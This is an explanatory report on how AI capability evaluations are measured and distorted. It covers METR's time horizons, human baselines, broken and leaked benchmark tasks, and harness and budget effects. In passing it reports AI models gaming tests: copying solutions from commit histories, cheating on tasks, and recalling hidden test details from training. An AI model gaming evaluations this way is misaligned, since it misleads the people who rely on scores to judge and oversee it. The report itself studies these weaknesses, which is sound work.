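Witkin considers METR's human baselines so poor that the whole time-horizon graph is unsalvageable. He objects that around three people per task, drawn from one social network, cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone "humans". He also objects to hourly pay in a study that measures time. METR's bonuses included half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task for anyone who succeeded, and the full rate multiplied by that average for the fastest person. On a task with an average of 4 hours and a rate of $100, these bonuses would be $200 and $400. Someone who succeeds but does not expect to be the fastest earns another $100 for every extra hour and loses nothing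 by taking longer.

His other main evidence is the gap between contractors and maintainers. He concludes from it that the recorded times, and so the horizons, are too long, "possibly by quite a lot". He argues that this error also affects the trend because it is not uniform, since specialists would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. With specialists as the baseline, recorded times would fall most for the long tasks, the range of task lengths would narrow, and progress would look slower.

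METR did not comment before the article appeared, but in its published work it agrees that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take in ordinary work, and that top engineers would be faster. In the January 2026 note, Kwa wrote that the choices about baselines were judgement calls that could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. He thought the choices were reasonable and that consistency mattered most. He also wrote that the most important results were the slope of the trend and the date it implied for month-long tasks, and that the exact horizon of any one model mattered less.

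Several of Witkin's points are stronger against a comparison with humans than against a comparison between models. Both models are tested on the same tasks with the same recorded times, so their ranking doesn't depend on whether the contractors resembled the world's software engineers. His point about pay is also less clear-cut. METR says its payment scheme tempted people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Those attempts mostly became failures, which METR dropped, so the scheme may have lengthened the recorded times for successful attempts while removing some of the slowest people from the data. The evidence for the 5-to-18-fold gap comes from four issues in a project that METR had not designed to suit outsiders.

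The argument about long tasks is harder to answer. It describes the kind of error in the last row of the table, and METR has too few measured times for long tasks to rule it out. Witkin is also right that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. Anyone who uses horizons to claim a large advance should at least check whether the advance remains when the human times for the longest tasks are cut by about half.

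### What a baseline report should include

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, sets out what an AI developer should disclose about a human baseline. Its requirements apply just as well to software:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them, including anything in the recruitment likely to bias the sample;
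- the participants' results;
- the conditions under which they worked, and any important differences from the conditions for the AI system.

A developer with no human baseline should explain why a comparison with people would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or experts' judgements. METR discloses a good deal by this standard, enough that Witkin could build most of his case from METR's own papers.

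*TasteVal* shows how to prevent some of these weaknesses. Its organisers paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting the task, which narrows the gap between an outsider and someone who already knows the area. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing power and time. They all used the same AI model to write their code, but were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Scores can be compared with the experts' results and with a "naive" baseline, a deliberately weak submission that any serious attempt should beat.

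The human baseline in *TasteVal* is the best attempt on each task, so it rises with the number of experts hired, even if they are no more skilled. If each expert has a 30% chance of an excellent result, the best of two attempts will be excellent 51% of the time, and the best of five 83%. An evaluator who compares a model with the best human attempt should report how many attempts each side had.

### Baselines in money

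Time is a poor unit for measuring research effort because experiments can cost more than the people who run them. In July 2026, METR proposed the "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure also counts partial progress that a pass/fail score would record as failure.

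METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. The problem resembles real AI research in that people had already worked hard on it, and at least one technique invented for the contest has come into wide use.

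METR first estimated the cost of a 1% improvement by humans. It interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which together took 142 hours and brought a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. It also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind every record from the code changes and discussions. The model's estimates were too low for the six records METR could check, so METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

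This price could be far off. It excludes the research that contributors borrowed from published papers. One of the two contributors also reported about 500 hours of thinking and discussion over the year, spread over 18 records. That would add about 28 hours per record, more than doubling the average of 24 hours in the interviews. METR also left out the contributors' computing costs because they were small, at $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor across all their records. The agents' costs include computing, which made up 70 to 90% of the total in most runs.

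METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve on record 78, set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR ran their solutions again, so their expenditure horizons are zero. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that keeps the fastest of many attempts will keep some that were fast by chance. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, for a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, for a horizon of $3,300. The speedrun's maintainer rejected some of these two models' changes as brittle, and the acceptable ones accounted for only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's.

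These sums are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates has gone into the speedrun. METR expects little further gain from running the agent again once it has spent its $3,300, because agents seem able to find only some kinds of improvement, mostly adjustments to settings, and the first run uses those up. If agents' returns ever stop falling faster than humans' do, the two curves will no longer cross and there will be no expenditure horizon. If that held across the field, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

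METR also recalculated the horizons of the two best models with other prices for human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

An error in the human baseline distorts results more here than it does for time horizons. Raising the price of human progress tenfold multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by 120 and GPT-5.5's by 59, and at the lowest price GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon. This happens because of the shape of the agents' progress curves. At $1,000 per 1%, people progress so cheaply that they overtake the agents almost immediately, so the horizon depends on which agent happened to find an improvement in its first $200. At $10,000 per 1%, it depends on how much each agent had achieved by the end. Opus 4.8's horizon at that price, $14,400, exceeds the $10,000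 budget, so it must rest on an assumption about what further spending would have achieved. METR's observation that the models' order is "roughly preserved" is fair for the two higher prices.

The modest results also contrast with the low cost of AI on ordinary test tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks as long as their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost. Both findings can be true because the tasks differ. METR's usual tasks have a known solution that skilled people can reach in a set time, and most need few expensive experiments. In the speedrun, the easy improvements had already been made before the agents started, and METR thinks its own setup encouraged them to waste money on experiments.

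The main weakness of the NanoGPT results for judging a new model is that METR made only one long run per model, so the $1,000 gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be luck. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which were all out by the time of the article. METR also did not measure people working with an agent, which is how most researchers use AI.

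## Choosing tasks: coverage, defects, leaked answers and ceilings

The choice of tasks can create the appearance of an advance or hide a real one. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the ratio of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon to GPT-5's fell from 2.1 to 1.5, although neither model had changed.

### A few tasks in the decisive range

A suite of hundreds of tasks may have only a few at the level where the best models start to fail, and those few largely determine the result. In December 2025, METR published its first horizon for Opus 4.5, a record 4 hours 49 minutes. The post *How to game the METR plot*, published the same day, objected that METR's suite had only 14 tasks between about 1 and about 4 hours long, the range over which the best models' horizons had risen during 2025.

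The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It passed about 60% of the tasks that take people 1 to 2 hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it passed none of the tasks that take 2 to 4 hours. There were only six of those, mostly cybersecurity contests. The post's author suspects that Anthropic was avoiding cybersecurity training at the time because of the dangers. If so, that policy lowered a figure that people read as a measure of general software skill.

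The subjects of the tasks are also public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems without seeing the actual tasks. This might happen by accident, since AI companies already want models that are good at machine learning and cybersecurity.

A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the choice of curve does not produce the exponential trend. A quick fit with a different curve gave the same trend, which appears because task lengths are spread over a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. The post's author largely accepted this but still thought the choice of subjects was a problem. A researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper agreed that the limited number and distribution of tasks was one of the main reasons people overrate time horizons.

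Another reader in the same discussion used METR's charts to estimate how far Opus 4.5 was ahead of the trend at each task length. It was about a month ahead on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, on trend at 4 to 8 hours, and about three months ahead at 8 to 16 hours. The headline horizon put it four and a half months ahead. These rough readings suggest that the 14 tasks in the critics' range were not the main source of the record and that the longer tasks mattered more. The suite also had only 14 tasks of 8 hours or more.

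Another comment gave raw scores of 75% for Opus 4.5 and 70% for GPT-5. On a suite of 170 equally weighted tasks, that gap is eight or nine tasks, and METR's formula converted it into a doubling of the horizon. The critics were therefore right to distrust the size of this advance. Their case against the long-term trend is weaker, because the trend uses models whose horizons range from seconds to hours, and no single group of 14 tasks affects them all.

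### What happened when METR changed the suite

The January 2026 update let METR check these results on more tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, leaving 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite unchanged. It usually removed or revised tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat. The added tasks were HCAST tasks that had passed quality checks since the original study, and they helped raise the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31.

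The table shows METR's horizons for four models on both suites. All the values contain the curve-fitting error that METR corrected in March.

| Model | Horizon on 170 tasks | Ratio to the row above | Horizon on 228 tasks | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | – | 60 minutes | – |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 1.7 | 121 minutes | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 1.5 | 214 minutes | 1.8 |
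| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 2.1 | 320 minutes | 1.5 |

On the old tasks, GPT-5 looked like a modest step and Opus 4.5 like a large one, but the new tasks reversed this. An evaluator looking for the release that departed from the trend would have picked Opus 4.5 using the old suite and GPT-5 using the new one.

The additional long tasks made the estimates more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from about 21 hours to about 12. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but found that this explained little of the change.

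The update also shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary, treated faster progress as the most important news in the update. METR was more cautious, because it thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so followed a slightly different trend. It still considered the new suite better overall, so 131 days may well be more accurate, but the drop from 165 doesn't show that AI progress itself sped up.

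Coverage also depends on the kind of task. METR found that time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Its staff mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in one or two years. That keeps a suite useful for longer, but the hardest tasks then reflect their authors' guesses about where models will improve next.

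### Defective tasks in three coding benchmarks

Some tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, and some have tests that accept wrong ones. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of software engineering, has 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair. Its change must pass hidden tests, which mostly come from the project's own repair. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released this version in 2024.

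OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the benchmark's tasks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

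In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In one task, a tool has to recognise Python's type hints, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.

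OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for models, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect engineer would score 84%, about 3 points above the record, so even an enormous advance in skill could have looked small.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation. In the audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

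Only about 70% of the benchmark's tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be undeserved. The engineers found that in 9.4% of all tasks, the main problem was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. A model may also have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training. The rise to 80.3% is therefore not a clean measure of how much better models became at writing software.

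In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. They also repaired the tasks and ran the models again. They used AI agents to collect users' complaints, read the records of past attempts and run each task's reference solution, the answer known to be correct. Human maintainers then decided what to change. The agents could not have done this alone, since they missed 29% of the tasks that needed repair, and the maintainers made no change to 43% of the tasks the agents flagged.

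The audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, and some tasks had more than one kind:

- In 57% of the 28, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One task had a hidden requirement that a database file remain identical down to the last byte.
- In 43%, something outside the task had changed since release, such as a software package or a website.
- In 29%, the test environment did not provide enough memory, time or other resources.

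The changes since release matter especially when comparing models tested at different times. If a website that a task depends on disappears in June, a model tested in May could pass the task when a better model tested in July cannot. An evaluator who compares the July score with the published May score will then underestimate the advance. Rerunning the older model at the same time as the new one avoids this.

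### Why defects distort levels more than rankings

After the repairs, the scores of the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues tested changed by up to 12 points, but the agents' ranking stayed almost the same. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order.

A task that no model can pass lowers every model's score without changing their order. A defect can change the order when it affects some models more than others. The table shows this with two hypothetical models and a benchmark of 100 tasks, 20 of them broken. Model A can really do 80 of the tasks, and model B can do 90.

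| What is wrong with the 20 broken tasks | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no defects) | 80 | 90 |
| They reject every solution and are as hard as the rest | 64 | 72 |
| They reject every solution and are the hardest tasks, of which A can do 5 and B 14 | 75 | 76 |
| They are as hard as the rest but accept remembered answers, and A remembers 10 | 74 | 72 |

If the broken tasks are typical, B's lead shrinks from 10 points to 8, which rarely matters. But nearly all of the lead disappears if the broken tasks are the hardest ones, because B's advantage was mostly on those. The worse model scores higher when the tests reward memorization.

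Of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks that were repaired, 19 were rated hard and only 2 easy on the benchmark's own scale. The repairs mostly helped agents strong enough to solve hard tasks, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower afterwards. Five tasks accounted for 63% of the total change. At most 15% of attempts at these tasks passed before the repairs, and more than half passed afterwards. Agents had often solved them correctly, but the tests had rejected the solutions.

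The correlation of 0.958 should only partly reassure anyone judging a new model, because the 19 agents ranged from very weak to very strong, and no plausible set of repairs would put a small open model above the leaders. A claim about the state of the art usually concerns two or three models near the top, where the repairs did affect the rankings. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, gained over 7 points more than its old score predicted and climbed three places, while Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness gained less than expected.

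### How evaluators detect leaked answers

A model may have seen a task and its solution during training, which researchers call contamination. Benchmarks made from open-source projects are especially prone to this, because AI companies train their models on the same projects.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1, and that the hidden tests would probably check for the new behaviour.

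To look for leaks systematically, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given each task's description, original repair and tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it had memorized. A judge model rated how much new detail the other model revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the description for at least some tasks. Gemini could produce details of both the description and the repair from a task's identification number alone.

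Such a test can prove that a model saw a task, but a model that fails to recite a repair may still find it easier to write because it once saw it. OpenAI also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and include many of the strongest coding models. The test also does not show how much the leaks raised scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. OpenAI did not report how many of them GPT-5.2 solved from memory, so this comparison shows only that memory could account for a gain of that size.

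Newer models probably benefit more from leaks. A benchmark's tasks stay the same while training data grows, so a later model may have been trained on repaired code, release notes and published solutions that didn't exist when an earlier model was trained. Larger models also tend to memorize more of their training data. Once models have solved most of the sound tasks, broken ones make up much of what is left, and on those a memorized function name can matter more than skill. Comparing a new model with an old one on an old public benchmark therefore tends to exaggerate the advance.

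Answers can also leak during the test itself. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes).

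Another check is to compare a model's results on public and private tasks. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks in its suite, with a request not to train on them. Leaving those out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it cut that of Opus 4.6 by 40%, as described above. Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5 on a few public tasks:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
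|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Finding a formula that fits the data | 0% | 83% |
| Solving programming contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting results from small training runs | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's shuffled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

A leak would produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was unusually good at other tasks that involve optimising a result. METR considers the scores legitimate. The outside evidence is consistent with that but does not prove it. With or without a leak, the five improvements add up to fewer than four extra tasks.

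### Why a nearly solved suite gives no upper limit

Scores on an ordinary benchmark bunch together near the top. Lee's example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with errors in about 6.5% of its questions. The leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024.

A time-horizon estimate, by contrast, can keep rising, but its upper limit disappears as failures become rare, because successes only show that a model's horizon is at least a certain length. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take people 16 hours, and the success curve has a slope of 1. By METR's formula, a model with a horizon of 32 hours should pass 67% of those tasks, one with 64 hours should pass 80%, and one with 128 hours should pass 89%. With ten such tasks, that is about 7, 8 and 9 passes. Doubling the horizon therefore adds only about one pass, a difference that luck can easily produce.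 If a model passes all ten, the results put almost no upper limit on its horizon.

Broken tasks make this worse, because models fail them for reasons unrelated to ability. These failures can make a suite seem to have an upper limit when it has none.

METR checked for both problems in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its staff read many failed attempts by an earlier version of the model. Most of the failures looked genuine, but seven tasks were faulty because they were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent did not have. Without those seven, the model's 50% horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, so the faulty tasks had lowered both estimates without reducing the new model's proportional lead. METR acknowledged that the check could only raise the estimates, because it looked for unfair failures and not for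 undeserved successes.

For the other check, METR invented a composite agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The suite could therefore have measured a horizon several times longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, so the ceiling did not cause that model's modest result.

The composite's score overstates how high a real model could score. Suppose ten agents each have a true success rate of 20% on a task and try it five times. The best of them will show a success rate of 40% or more about 95% of the time, purely by luck, and the composite's score includes that luck on every task. METR added that some of the winning attempts might have involved cheating, and thought that no real combination of agents limited to one attempt per task could come close to the composite's score.

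The headroom that METR found in November lasted about three months. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours on the enlarged suite, which had no tasks longer than about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14½ hours, to 8 or 20. The interval of 5 to 66 hours also shows how uncertain the estimate was. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, the record holder from two months earlier, and many people took it as a sign that progress was speeding up. Lee rightly concluded from that evidence that the acceleration could have been either real or a statistical artefact.

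By then METR's *Progress Report* (2026) was describing even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and added a warning to its page of estimates that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 12 hours, so Mythos Preview's lead over it could have been small or very large.

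A nearly solved suite can still give a lower limit on a model's horizon, which is enough for some purposes. If a company has promised extra security for any model with a horizon above 4 hours, an interval that starts at 5 hours shows that the promise applies. But a finding that a new model is *not* far beyond the state of the art needs an upper limit, which the suite can no longer give.

### Harder suites and what they change

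The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. At METR's lowest hourly rate, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it. Suites with longer tasks are therefore likely to rely even more on estimated times.

Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a suite in which models reimplement existing programs. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes Epoch's April 2026 report that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of 16,000 lines without help. Epoch believes the job would take a human engineer weeks. That is much longer than the 12 hours METR measured for the same model, but the two results need not conflict. Epoch's figure is a judgement about one task the model completed, while METR's is an estimate from many tasks. MirrorCode's tasks are also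 unusually well specified, because the model has an existing program to reproduce. METR's own suite with much longer tasks followed in November, and its results for GPT-6 Astra appear above.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers now revise the benchmark continuously. For version 4.0, they fixed 19 tasks and removed 8. The removed tasks included two whose solutions had become public and two that were saturated, meaning that every current model in the families tested solved them in all five attempts.

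Removing saturated tasks makes a benchmark better at separating strong models, but it also changes the percentage-point gaps between models. Suppose two models pass 50 and 60 of 100 tasks, and both pass the easiest 20. Without those 20, they pass 30 and 40 of 80, or 37.5% and 50%. The better model still passes 10 more tasks, but both scores have dropped and the gap has grown from 10 points to 12.5. An evaluator who compared the better model's new score with the weaker model's old score would see no advance, because both are 50%.

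Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show how an update affects old results. A change in the first number means the tasks or conditions have changed, so evaluators must rerun all models. A change in the second means only the scoring has changed, so evaluators can rescore the saved attempts. A change in the third leaves old results valid.

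## Running and scoring the models under the same rules

Even on the same tasks, a model's score depends on its harness, how much time and computation the evaluators allow, the computer that runs its programs, and the rules for counting a success. An earlier model's published score is a fair baseline only if all of these were the same when the new model was tested.

*BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026) tested agents on 101 bug repairs in Microsoft's business software. In the GitHub Copilot harness, Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 65.1% of the bugs and Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 59.8%, a lead of 5.3 points for the newer model. Opus 4.6 repaired 68.5% in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, and comparing that score with Opus 4.5's score in GitHub Copilot would give a lead of 8.7 points.

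### How much the harness changes a score

Sun and Hansen made four comparisons, changing either the harness or the model and keeping everything else the same. They ran each combination five times on every task. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

| What differed | Higher score | Lower score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
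| Harness, with Opus 4.5 | GitHub Copilot, 58.4% | Claude Code, 57.4% | 0.728 |
| Harness, with Opus 4.6 | Claude Code, 68.5% | GitHub Copilot, 65.1% | 0.075 |
| Model, in GitHub Copilot | Opus 4.6, 65.1% | Opus 4.5, 59.8% | 0.026 |
| Model, in GitHub Copilot | GPT-5.2-Codex, 60.8% | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 53.7% | 0.019 |

Both differences between models are statistically significant at the usual cutoff of 0.05, and neither difference between harnesses is. The harness may still have an effect, since changing it changed Opus 4.6's score by 3.4 points, almost two-thirds of its lead over Opus 4.5. Sun and Hansen also warn that four comparisons may not generalise.

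Larger experiments also found that the model usually matters more than the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between harnesses 0.3%. The harness had more effect on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a model used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. If the evaluators had set a tight token limit, that difference could have affected its score.

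*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared harnesses while keeping the model fixed, and found that eight of twelve differences were within 5 points. Switching harness changed the outcome on about 13% of a set of hard tasks, but so did rerunning the same harness, so much of the apparent harness effect may be chance. The paper also cites a benchmark on which scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model, and 16.8 points across twelve models with one harness. Adjacent models in that ranking were only about 1.5 points apart on average, so a 5-point harness effect could easily reorder the leaders.

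The harness matters most when it leaves out something the model needs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* mentions a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 tokens at a time and changed how the harness managed that space. The improved harness shortened old tool results and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model then completely solved 72 of 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 43. Most current models can take in far more than 20,480 tokens, so the gain is probably unusually large, but long tasks can fill a larger space too.

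### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Memory also explains an extreme recent difference in scores between harnesses, though not on a software benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules and goals the model must work out for itself. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result in the Standard harness.

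OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

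News coverage of Astra often mixed the two harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That gap is 92 points, but with both models on the Standard harness it is 55 points (62.7% against 7.8%), so the change of harness accounted for about two-fifths of the apparent advance. Astra was still far ahead of Sol, but the mismatch would have been enough to make two equally capable models look far apart.

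### One common harness or each model's best

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare all models through the same minimal interface, and now publishes results from both harnesses. OpenAI prefers tests that use its own products' settings. It argues that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that customers use them this way. OpenAI benefits from that choice, but the argument has some merit. When a harness deletes earlier reasoning, the score partly reflects how well a model works without something it was trained to rely on, and other developers' models may rely on it less.

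Vats and Golev (2026) argue for a common harness in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* because otherwise nobody can separate the model's contribution from the harness's. They ran two models in three harnesses and found that each harness had its own typical failures, such as idle loops or running out of turns, regardless of the model.

Using the same harness for every model can still favour one of them. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared simple and elaborate harnesses on several kinds of software task. On familiar bug-repair tasks, elaborate harnesses helped stronger models less, perhaps because developers had trained those models on similar tasks. On newer and more complex tasks, only the latest models could consistently use elaborate harnesses well. A simple shared harness may therefore exaggerate a strong model's lead on familiar tasks and understate it on new ones.

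Giving each model its best harness measures what a skilled user could achieve with it. This is usually closer to what matters for safety, because an AI company's researchers will not limit themselves to a minimal harness. But the comparison is fair only if evaluators put similar effort into both models' harnesses. If a developer spends weeks improving the harness for its new model and compares its score with an old model's published score, the gap partly reflects those weeks of work. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which was released before Astra, had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

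METR chooses each model's harness using a small set of development tasks, separate from the tasks that produce the score. If an evaluator instead picked the harness that did best on the scored tasks, the choice would partly reflect luck, which would inflate the model's score.

METR's two usual harnesses are general-purpose. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, other copies propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. People often suspect that these harnesses underestimate models that would do better in their developers' own products. METR (2026) tested this with two models on its enlarged task suite:

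- Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, about what a coin toss would give.
- GPT-5 had a longer horizon in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Triframe in 14.5% of samples, so Codex was probably no better and may have been worse.

The products may have no advantage here because their developers built them for conversation with a user. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended its work by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR also found that its scoring had rejected some correct answers from the product harnesses because of extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored them. Without that check, an evaluator would have blamed the harnesses for a scoring error.

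METR's test leaves some doubt because it used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI adapted for coding, which might work much better in Codex. METR doubts that this version would more than double the horizon. But a doubling is about as large as the biggest steps METR measured between leading models in 2025, so even a much smaller effect could change a judgement about a new model.

METR had already seen a model do worse in its developer's own harness in November 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's harness, but METR estimated that its horizon in Codex was less than an hour. A simple harness with automatic summaries also seemed to do worse than METR's. The task sets were not identical, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even so, an evaluator who tested the new model in Codex and used GPT-5's published 2 hours 17 minutes as the baseline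 would have reported a large decline.

### When a budget is large enough

METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had given any model. METR had to use a newer OpenAI interface that made its harness consume more tokens per action, so the previous limit would have allowed fewer actions.

To check whether the budget was large enough, METR calculated what the horizon would have been at each smaller budget, counting every attempt still unfinished at that point as a failure. If the horizon is still rising at the limit, the model might have done better with a larger budget. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, so more tokens would probably not have changed METR's conclusion. In its later test of Claude Code, METR was less sure that 8 million tokens were enough for Opus 4.5, so it repeated the measurement with 32 million and found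 that the horizon barely changed.

Equal token limits do not always give models an equal chance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens over the full set of runs, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 also sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. A company choosing a tool may reasonably count that against Sonnet 5. An evaluator who wants to know what the models can do should raise each model's limit until further increases make little difference, even if the final limits differ.

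Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, needs the same care. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows curves over a range of effort levels instead of single scores, so readers can compare models at similar levels.

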